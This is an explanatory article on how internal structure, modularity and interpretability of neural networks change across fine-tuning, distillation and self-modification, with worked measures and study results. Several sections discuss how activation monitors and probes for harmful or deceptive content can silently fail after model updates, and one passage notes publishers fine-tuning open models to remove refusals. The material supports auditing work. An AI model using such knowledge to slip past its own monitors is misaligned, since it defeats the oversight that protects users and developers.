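# Whether modular and interpretable structure survives repeated fine-tuning, distillation and self-modification

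## What does it mean for a model's structure to survive a change?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers little by little until the program does well on examples. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind. Their developers usually train a finished model further on new data or train a smaller model to imitate it, and some systems now alter themselves. These steps produce a chain of models, in which each model after the first is made by changing or imitating the one before it. At each step, the parent is the earlier model and the successor is the later one.

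Researchers look inside models, find parts that seem to do particular jobs, and build tools for reading what those parts compute. Nearly all of these findings describe one model at one point in time. A separate question is how much of a finding still holds for that model's successor, or for a model twenty steps later. This includes both whether the model's division into modules lasts and whether people can still read its internals.

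### Inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. When the network runs on an input, it computes a second set of numbers, the activations, layer by layer. These vary with the input. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations, multiplies them by weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. Each position in a layer's list of activations is called a neuron, or hidden unit.

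Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from the total and adds it back. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added.

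A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a pattern in that space that corresponds to a concept, such as "this text is in French". Often the pattern is a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it. These directions don't necessarily line up with neurons, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have traced the circuit that the small model GPT-2 uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

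### How a parent becomes a successor

A language model's main training, or pretraining, consists of predicting raw text in vast quantities. Afterwards a developer has several ways to change it:

- Continued pretraining is more of the same, usually on one kind of text such as code.
- Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with the answers the developer wants.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training is the usual name for the supervised and reinforcement learning that follows the main run.
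- LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix a small correction with few free numbers.
- Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student may start from random weights, in which case the teacher's internals can influence it only through those outputs.
- Self-modification is any change that a system makes to itself. It may alter its own weights, or it may rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A change to the scaffold leaves the weights exactly as they were.

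People do much of this work on models released by strangers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed publicly shared modified versions of popular open models and found that their publishers had used supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, several kinds of preference and reinforcement training, and direct edits to the weights. Some of the publishers were trying to stop the model from refusing requests.

### Five things that can survive

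"The structure survived" can mean at least five different things:

1. The behaviour survives if the same inputs still give the same outputs.
2. The information survives if the activations still contain it in some form, so that a newly trained reader could extract it.
3. The location survives if that information still sits in the same place and along the same direction, so that the old reader works unchanged.
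4. The mechanism survives if the model still uses the information in the same way to produce its output.
5. The division into modules survives if separate parts still do separate jobs.

A change can preserve one of these without preserving another. Behaviour is the easiest to check and probably the weakest guide to the others. Sun and Toneva (2026) showed its weakness in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by hand-building six small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six sort the list and then check it, while the other two look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each design, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 models scored above 96%, so accuracy is almost no guide to which algorithm a model uses. The models' activations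 do distinguish the algorithms. On a score that approaches 1 when two groups of models are indistinguishable by their internal representations, different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with each other and only 0.01 with the counting designs.

Those models are artificial, but the John-and-Mary sentence gives a natural case. Earlier work found that GPT-2 models complete it with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Sun and Toneva measured scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

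A model may also keep information after a change but stop using it. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations can show that the model holds a piece of information, but Barez and colleagues stress that only an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and observing the output, shows that the model uses it. A successor could therefore still represent that a request is dangerous even though that feature no longer leads it to refuse.

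### A rotation that the outputs do not show

Information can stay in a network while its location changes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network with no non-linear functions. Its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weight matrices. If a matrix *O* rotates the hidden layer and the second layer undoes the rotation, the new network computes *W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x*. Since *O*⁻¹*O* cancels, the output is the same for every input.

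Numbers make the trouble visible. Suppose the inputs are *a* and *b*, and the parent simply copies them into its two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Its first output is twice *a* and its second is three times *b*. The successor is the same network after a rotation of about 53 degrees. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1:

| | Parent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit *h*₁ | *a* = 2 | 0.6*a* − 0.8*b* = 0.4 |
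| Hidden unit *h*₂ | *b* = 1 | 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* = 2.2 |
| First output | 2*h*₁ = 4 | 1.2*h*₁ + 1.6*h*₂ = 4 |
| Second output | 3*h*₂ = 3 | −2.4*h*₁ + 1.8*h*₂ = 3 |

Someone who had learned from the parent that the first hidden unit holds *a*, and still read *a* from that unit, would now get 0.4 instead of 2. No test of the outputs would reveal the error. The successor still holds *a* in full, since 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ gives exactly 2, so someone who can refit their readout on a few examples from the successor loses nothing.

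This trick works in some parts of real networks but not in others. Brown and colleagues tried it on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer, froze it, and retrained all the later layers to compensate. Retraining failed, and the damage was about as bad as if the frozen layers had never been trained. It failed because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons matter. Even there, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that one can often reorder the hidden units, or rescale them and compensate in the next layer, without changing what the network computes.

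The residual stream can change in more ways without affecting the computation. No operation in it singles out particular axes, so a rotation preserves the computation as long as every component that reads from the stream or writes to it rotates to match. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved a related result for two models that give identical output scores on every input. If their final layers are the same size and neither leaves any dimension unused, an invertible linear map (plus a constant shift, where the output layer has one) connects their final hidden activations. Every linear probe of one model's final hidden activations therefore has an exact counterpart for the other, generally with different coefficients.

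None of this shows that fine-tuning rotates a model's coordinates. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and there is no obvious pressure for its coordinates to rotate. But when a distilled student starts from random weights, nothing ties its coordinates to the teacher's. Brown and colleagues found that even wide networks trained in the same way from different random starts do not end up with matching neurons.

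### Two senses of "modular"

The rotation also eliminated the network's structural modularity, the degree to which a network splits into groups with many connections within them and few between them. In the parent, *a* and *b* travel along two paths with no connections between them. In the successor, every input feeds every hidden unit, and every hidden unit feeds every output.

Functional modularity is the degree to which separate parts do separate jobs. The usual test is to disable a part and see what breaks. In the parent, setting the first hidden unit to zero makes the first output fail and leaves the second at 3. In the successor, the same change makes both outputs wrong, at 3.52 and 3.96. Removing the direction that now carries *a*, instead of a single unit, again makes only the first output fail, so the successor's functions are still separate when its parts are taken to be directions.

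Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in networks that had learned it through training. In networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks, they tried to knock out each task in a pair while sparing the other. In one type of network, selecting individual neurons gave a separation score of 0.00. Allowing a rotation first raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any well-behaved linear map raised it to 0.47. A report that a model "lost its modularity" therefore means little unless we know whether modularity was measured in neurons or in directions.

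Sometimes the loss of structure seems to be more than a change of coordinates. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks of the same shape that draw skulls that look the same. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network over many generations by picking images they liked. The researchers trained the second, from random weights, to reproduce the first one's picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, separate neurons handle the eyes and the mouth, and changing one weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight smears the whole image. To check whether the copy only looked disordered in the chosen coordinates, the researchers examined other sets of axes and moved the weights in random directions, and the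 disorder remained. These are very small networks that each draw one picture, so the result shows that such a loss is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is in language models.

Even a model that has not been changed can have modular structure without functionally specialised modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studied networks made of two groups of 25 neurons, gave each group its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the number of connections between the groups. Specialisation stayed weak even when only about a tenth of the possible cross-connections were present, although such a network counts as highly modular on the standard structural scale. Specialisation rose sharply only when the groups had almost no connections between them.

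The converse also happens. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained ordinary networks, with no modules built in for the purpose, to do two additions at once, then found and deleted the weights that the first addition needed. In a recurrent network, accuracy on the first addition fell to 2% while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Although the two tasks were identical, the network had learned to add twice instead of reusing one part.

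### Modular does not mean readable

Interpretability is how well a given reader, with given tools, can correctly say what a model's internals compute. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) also defines it relative to a reader, requiring explanations in terms that a human with the relevant domain knowledge can understand. A model can therefore become more interpretable without changing, because somebody invented a better tool.

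Mixture-of-experts models show that a modular system can still be hard to interpret. Such a model contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The design explicitly divides the model into parts, but most experts don't match a single topic such as medicine or poetry. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert and grouped them by meaning. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the 20 features fell into 11.3 unrelated groups on average, compared with one for a single-topic expert and about 16.6 for random assignment.

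Other groups report more success with finer tools. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as narrow task specialists, for example in closing brackets in LaTeX. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found an expert for which 86.7% of the sampled feature descriptions concern Java programming. Lasy and colleagues themselves had partial success with explanations that list several topics per expert. These results probably conflict less than they appear to, because the groups used different methods and different standards for calling an expert "readable".

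A linear classifier is the opposite case. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. It has no modules, because every input feeds the same sum, yet *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives it as an example of a "totally understandable" model.

Even so, modules tend to help. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), human evaluators found a modular question-answering network easier to understand than a leading non-modular one. But when the researchers had trained the modular network to follow expert-written plans, people were worse at predicting when it would fail.

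### Why an audit of the parent may not cover the successor

Examining a model thoroughly takes a lot of work, so people reuse the results for related models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows this in some cases. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, a developer can skip independent external evaluation of a model by showing that it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The two models must have comparable benchmark results and be alike in other characteristics, such as architecture. Organisations that download a fine-tuned model from a public hub may rely on the safety work done on its ancestor without showing any such similarity, which *Safety Direction Adapter* describes as a supply-chain risk.

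*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested successive training stages of the open model OLMo 3 and found that measured safety changed between them. Evaluators can catch such changes in behaviour by rerunning the same tests, but findings about a model's internals are harder to carry over. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, and models with different mechanisms can have the same benchmark scores. If an auditor certified the parent model using a monitor that reads one particular direction for signs of deception, relying on that monitor after fine-tuning assumes the direction hasn't moved, which neither the benchmarks nor the architecture can confirm.

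## How can a change in internal structure be measured?

An auditor has to compare the successor directly with its parent to find out whether a monitored direction has moved. The comparison can use the two models' weights, their activations, the way their parts group into modules, the circuit behind one behaviour, or how well a reading tool built on the parent works on the successor. Each comparison misses some changes, and several also detect changes that don't affect what the model computes.

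### Weights

Fine-tuning normally keeps the shape of every weight matrix, so each matrix *W* in the parent has a counterpart *W*′ in the successor. Cosine similarity treats the two as long lists of numbers and measures how nearly proportional the lists are:

cos(*W*, *W*′) = ⟨*W*, *W*′⟩ / (‖*W*‖ ‖*W*′‖)

The numerator multiplies each entry by its counterpart and adds up the products. ‖*W*‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and one near 0 that they have no more in common than two random lists. The relative Frobenius distance gives the size of the change as a fraction of the original:

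*ε* = ‖*W*′ − *W*‖ / ‖*W*‖

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) averages the cosine and the distance over the matrices of one transformer block. A block consists of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both numbers are needed to describe a change, because doubling every weight leaves the cosine at 1 while the distance rises from 0 to 1.

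Both measures can register a large change when neurons are reordered, even though reordering leaves the computation unchanged. If the two hidden units that copy *a* and *b* swap places along with their connections, the cosine drops from 1 to 0 for each of the two weight matrices and the distance rises from 0 to 1.41. Wang shuffled the 8,960 MLP neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output changed only by rounding error, but the cosine between its MLP and that of the instruction-tuned successor fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in three models cut the cosine of their attention weights from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Rescaling some channels and compensating in the next layer, which also preserves the computation, left the cosine above 0.94 but multiplied the distance by 7 to 23.

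Low weight similarity is therefore weak evidence that structure has gone. High similarity is better evidence that it has survived, at least in the sense that neurons have stayed in place, since Wang could not have found cosines near 1 if post-training had shuffled them. But the remaining difference can still matter. In Llama-3.2-1B, every block of the instruction-tuned model has a cosine of at least 0.990 with the base model. Yet when Wang blended the base model's weights back into the last block alone, the loss on ordinary text rose by up to about 2.76 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 16 on average. The same blending had almost no effect in blocks 2 to 14.

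### Activations

Comparing activations avoids having to decide which weights matter. One runs the same inputs through the parent and successor models and records a chosen layer's activations as matrices *H* and *H*′, respectively, with one row per input. Relative drift is ‖*H*′ − *H*‖ / ‖*H*‖.

Measured drift depends on the input text, so a drift figure means little without a description of that text. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the relative root-mean-square change in activations for a model trained on a sequence of tasks through one shared LoRA adapter. The change was 97% on general mathematics text and 39% on code.

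Relative drift also counts a pure change of coordinates as a change. It is 89% for every input in the two-unit network with the rotated hidden layer.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, removes this sensitivity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks with different random starts, whose neurons have no natural pairing. Their idea was to compare relations between inputs. For each model, take the activations on *n* inputs, subtract each neuron's average, and fill in an *n*-by-*n* table with the dot product of every pair of inputs. Two inputs that the model represents alike get a large entry. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, and it equals

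CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where *X* and *Y* are the centred activations. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two layers may have different widths.

A rotation changes no dot product, so CKA for the rotated two-unit network is exactly 1. Scaling all activations by the same factor multiplies every entry of the table by one constant, which doesn't change the cosine. CKA can therefore show whether the successor still groups inputs as the parent did, but not whether a monitor that reads the old direction will still work. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) addresses this by reporting both CKA and a plain cosine between the two models' activations for each input. If the cosine is low and CKA is near 1, the space has probably just rotated.

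Kornblith and colleagues argue against similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions more than others. They proved that such a measure gives the same score to every pair of layers in which each layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Language models often meet the first condition, because they have thousands of neurons per layer and researchers often test them on a few hundred inputs.

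With so few inputs, CKA can score unrelated activations as highly similar. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random activations with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables of similarities between inputs are close to zero except on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and the two diagonals match. For data of this kind, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of inputs. A corrected version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

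Even with the correction, it is unclear what score counts as high. Seven pretrained models with no shared ancestry scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another on the corrected measure, with an average of 0.69. When their weights were reset to random values, the average fell to 0.46, so part of the similarity comes from architecture and part from training on similar text. In a related test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned successor and 0.685 with an unrelated, larger Qwen model. A CKA of 0.7 between parent and successor therefore shows only that both are trained language models.

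CKA can also change while a model's behaviour stays almost the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen beforehand, with almost no effect on the models' behaviour. In the comparisons the survey collects, no measure of representational similarity tracked behaviour best on every test.

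### Modules

To measure structural modularity, one first turns the network into a graph. The most common score for a graph is Newman's modularity *Q*, after the physicist Mark Newman. Given a division of the nodes into modules, it compares the share of edges that fall inside modules with the share that chance would put there:

*Q* = Σ [ *L*ᶜ/*m* − (*d*ᶜ/2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over the modules. Here *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph, *L*ᶜ is the number inside module *c*, and *d*ᶜ is the sum of the degrees (numbers of connections) of the module's nodes. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside the module if the graph were rewired at random with each node keeping its degree. *Q* is 0 when the division is no better than chance, and also when all nodes are in a single module.

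Take two triangles joined by one edge, with each triangle as a module. There are 7 edges, 3 of them inside each triangle, and the nodes of each triangle have 7 connections in total. So

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

Now add three more edges between the triangles. The graph has 10 edges, each triangle still has 3 inside, and each triangle's nodes have 10 connections. For the same division,

*Q* = 2 × [3/10 − (10/20)²] = 0.10

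No edge inside a triangle has changed, and the modules have nearly dissolved into their surroundings.

*Q* contains no information about which nodes belong together. If the successor also consisted of two triangles joined by one edge, but with different nodes in them, *Q* would again be 0.36. Normalised mutual information, or NMI, covers this case by comparing two divisions *A* and *B* of the same nodes:

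NMI = 2*I*(*A*; *B*) / (*H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*))

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of division *A*, the uncertainty about which module a randomly picked node is in. *I*(*A*; *B*) is how much knowing a node's module in *A* reduces the uncertainty about its module in *B*. Some versions divide by a different average of the two entropies. NMI is 1 for identical divisions and 0 for unrelated ones, but a small change can lower it sharply. If the two triangles swap one node each, four of the six nodes still share a module with a node from their original triangle, but NMI is only 0.08.

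NMI can miss a loss of modularity that *Q* detects. Adding the three extra edges lowered *Q* from 0.36 to 0.10, but NMI would still be 1 as long as the two triangles remained the best division. Since each measure can miss changes that the other detects, it makes sense to report both.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, measure this change in mixture-of-experts models. Their nodes are the experts in one layer, and the weight of the edge between two experts is the share of tokens that the router sends to both. They keep the strongest tenth of the edges and use Louvain, a standard search algorithm, to look for the division with the highest *Q*, calculated from edge weights instead of edge counts. Then they compute the NMI between the parent's division and the successor's. They also report a simpler measure, top-*k* overlap, which is the fraction of a token's experts that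 are the same in both models. These measures show which experts are used together, but not how well the model performs. In one of their experiments, forcing the router to follow its old pattern preserved the communities, but performance collapsed.

For ordinary networks, the graph usually comes from the weights, and sparsity can then be mistaken for modularity. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), since superseded by later papers from the same group, treats neurons as nodes and the absolute values of weights as edge weights. It uses the normalised cut instead of *Q*. The normalised cut is the weight of the edges leaving each module divided by the total weight attached to that module's nodes, summed over modules, so lower values mean more modularity. The two triangles score 0.29 with one joining edge and 0.80 with four.

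The researchers trained small image classifiers, deleted 90% of the weights, and compared each network with 320 copies that had their weights shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower cut than every one of their shuffled copies. On a harder set of photographs, only one in ten did, and five were less modular than all of their copies. The most useful result for tracking a chain of models came from networks trained on pure noise, which learned nothing. Deleting weights lowered their average cut from 2.34 to 2.09, which on its own would suggest that modules had emerged, but shuffled copies scored 2.08.

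None of these graphs shows what the modules do. To find the weights that a task needs, Csordás and colleagues froze the trained weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. They trained the mask for performance on the task, with a penalty for each weight kept. Inverting the mask removes the weights it had kept, which gives the deletion test for functional modularity.

The overlap between two masks can be measured in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number of weights in either mask, while intersection over minimum divides it by the number in the smaller mask. If addition used a subset of the weights that multiplication uses, intersection over minimum would be 1, but intersection over union could be low. In one experiment, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself limits how high intersection over union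 can be. To track a module from a parent model to its successor, one could learn the mask on the parent and apply it unchanged to the successor, but a failure might mean only that the weights had moved to different positions in the network.

### Circuits

Researchers use two basic experiments to locate a circuit. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero or to its average and measure how far accuracy falls. Patching is more precise. They run the model on a clean input, such as the sentence in which John gives the drink to Mary, and on a corrupted version with a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives it to John. They then copy a single component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "John", that component carries information the answer depends on.

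Patching takes one run per component, and there may be hundreds of thousands of neurons to test, so researchers use approximations. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted runs by the rate at which the answer changes with that activation, averaged over points between the two inputs. This scores all components together, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit.

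The usual way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The same formula is stricter when applied to edges. Suppose component 1 feeds 2 and 2 feeds 3 in the parent, while 1 and 2 both feed 3 in the successor. The overlap is 1 for components but one third for edges.

A given overlap is hard to interpret, and the best evidence so far comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). Li and Subramani studied five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the John-and-Mary task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top tenth of components by score. A task's circuit is the set of components selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, and once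 with individual MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage to a task from ablating its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between two discovery methods on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The figures in the upper two rows come from EAP-IG. The other method, relevance patching, gave a similar contrast.

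Circuits of heads and MLPs are thus stable from one example to the next but hardly specific to a task. When circuits are identified with EAP-IG, those of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. An overlap of 0.56 between a parent's addition circuit and its successor's may therefore show only that both models use the same general-purpose components. To support a claim that the addition mechanism survived, the two addition circuits would have to overlap clearly more with each other than with other tasks' circuits.

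Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but so few neurons recur across examples that a low overlap between parent and successor could come from the choice of examples. Comparing two circuits from the parent, each found on a different half of the examples, would show how much of the difference is noise. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons in only one model, where feature circuits behaved almost exactly like neuron circuits.

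The overlap of 0.23 between methods is perhaps the most troubling result for work on chains. It was measured on the same model and the same task, yet it is less than half the overlap between different tasks under one method. A team that mapped the parent's circuit with last year's technique and the successor's with this year's could therefore report a drastic change even if the circuit had not changed.

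Ablating components in both models is a sounder test than measuring overlap, because it measures what the components do. The results still vary by task. Deleting the components found only in addition's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, as one would hope if they were a real addition mechanism. But deleting the neuron circuit for the John-and-Mary task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

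### Frozen probes

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a model's activations. Researchers collect prompts with labels, such as harmful and harmless, and record the activation *h* that each prompt produces at one layer. Training finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. A frozen probe applies the *w* and *b* trained on the parent's activations to the successor's activations.

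The standard score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measures survival as

ΔAUC = AUC on the successor − AUC on the parent

with the same held-out prompts for both. Duan fixed the criteria before the main run. A fall of at least 0.05 counts as a big drop, an AUC below 0.70 on the successor counts as failure, and probes that scored below 0.75 on the parent don't enter the analysis.

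A large drop in a probe's performance can mean that the information is gone or that it has only moved. Duan trained new probes on the success
models' activations and recovered most of the lost performance, so in most cases the information had moved.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a deployed monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but harmless prompts can cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, then replaced the model with its successor. Across their 18 main comparisons, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Checking a monitor after an update therefore requires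 measuring both the AUC and the false-alarm rate.

### Old sparse autoencoders

A probe reads one concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, produces a whole dictionary of features without labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions *d*ⱼ:

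*x* ≈ *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original and penalises or limits the number of active features. There are typically many more features than numbers in the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 80 to 320 active at a time. People or other models then name features from the text that activates them most.

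To test an old SAE on a successor, one feeds it the successor's activations and computes the share of variance that it leaves unexplained:

unexplained = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the mean activation. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. The error can rise above 1 when an SAE is used on a model it wasn't trained on. The relevant measure is the increase in error from parent to successor.

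An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, so a small rise in reconstruction error may not mean that the features survived. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%.

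The researchers then tested how well an SAE performs on a real model when part of the SAE stays random. In one variant they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
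|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

For the second row, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. A further test looks for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a programming language. On this test, even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting, both scoring 0.70.

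The result is a little less damning than it first looks. Most of the near-ties come from the soft-frozen variant, where a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to gain a component of 0.6 along a real feature. When the parts were truly random, the variance explained dropped to about 0.6, so that score does separate a trained dictionary from a random one.

Still, it weakens a common kind of survival claim. Suppose a team applies the parent's SAE to the successor and still finds features with convincing descriptions that match familiar concepts. A dictionary that had stayed close to random directions would have scored nearly as well, so the scores don't establish that these are the parent's features, or that they were the model's own features to begin with. If the old SAE explained only 0.6 of the successor's variance, it would do only as well as random directions fitted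 afresh.

Better evidence would come from testing whether individual features respond to the same texts in both models and whether suppressing them has the same effect. Running the same tests on a partly random SAE would provide a baseline. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, are another way to look for shared features, but Korznikov and colleagues did not run their baselines on them.

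### Which measure answers which question

| What may have survived | Measures that answer it | Measures that only give a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same tests, rerun on the successor's outputs | Weight cosine and relative Frobenius distance |
| Information | AUC of a probe retrained on the successor | CKA, with the bias correction |
| Location | ΔAUC of a frozen probe, with its false-alarm rate at the old threshold | Relative drift; weight cosine; variance the old SAE leaves unexplained |
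| Mechanism | Ablation and patching of the same components in both models | Overlap of nodes or edges, set against the overlap with other tasks' circuits |
| Division into modules | *Q* and NMI together for structure; inverted masks or ablation for function | *Q* alone; NMI alone; normalised cut without shuffled copies |

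## What does one round of fine-tuning change inside a model?

### A small change to almost every weight

Wang compared eight open base models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Post-training changed nearly all of the few hundred arrays that store each model's weights. None of the 291 arrays in Llama-3.1-8B stayed identical, and only 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B did. Yet the average cosine between a block's old and new weights was at least 0.990 in every block of all eight pairs. The mean relative distance between old and new weights ranged from 0.006 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. Wang's shuffling test implies that the neurons in these models kept their positions.

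Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, but in many directions at once. Wang tried to approximate the weight changes from post-training in three Qwen models with low-rank corrections like those LoRA uses. In 87 of 88 blocks, a correction within 5% of the real change needed more parameters than the block itself. Much of this spread across directions may not affect behaviour.

Continued pretraining moves the weights much further. Qwen's code and maths models start from the same base weights as its chat models, then train on large amounts of specialised text. Wang measured four of them and found cosines with the base model between 0.53 and 0.75, and distances between 0.31 and 0.83. Fully reshuffling the neurons would give far lower cosines, so many neurons have probably kept their positions while their weights changed a lot.

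To find out whether such differences matter, Wang blended the two models. For one block at a time, the blended weights were

*W*(*α*) = *αW* + (1 − *α*)*W*′

where *W* comes from the parent and *W*′ from the successor. Wang raised *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth and measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, then did the same for all blocks together. The two right-hand columns give the largest rise in loss, in nats.

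| Successor | Mean cosine | Mean distance | Blending one block | Blending all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, instruct | above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | above 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | above 0.999 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, code | 0.70 | 0.36 | 9.09 | 6.73 |
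| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.53 | 0.47 | 6.52 | 7.75 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same parent as the code and maths models, passed easily, with a largest rise of 0.006. The mismatch in the code model affects nearly the whole network, with a rise above 0.1 in 27 of the 28 blocks. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is confined to the first and last blocks.

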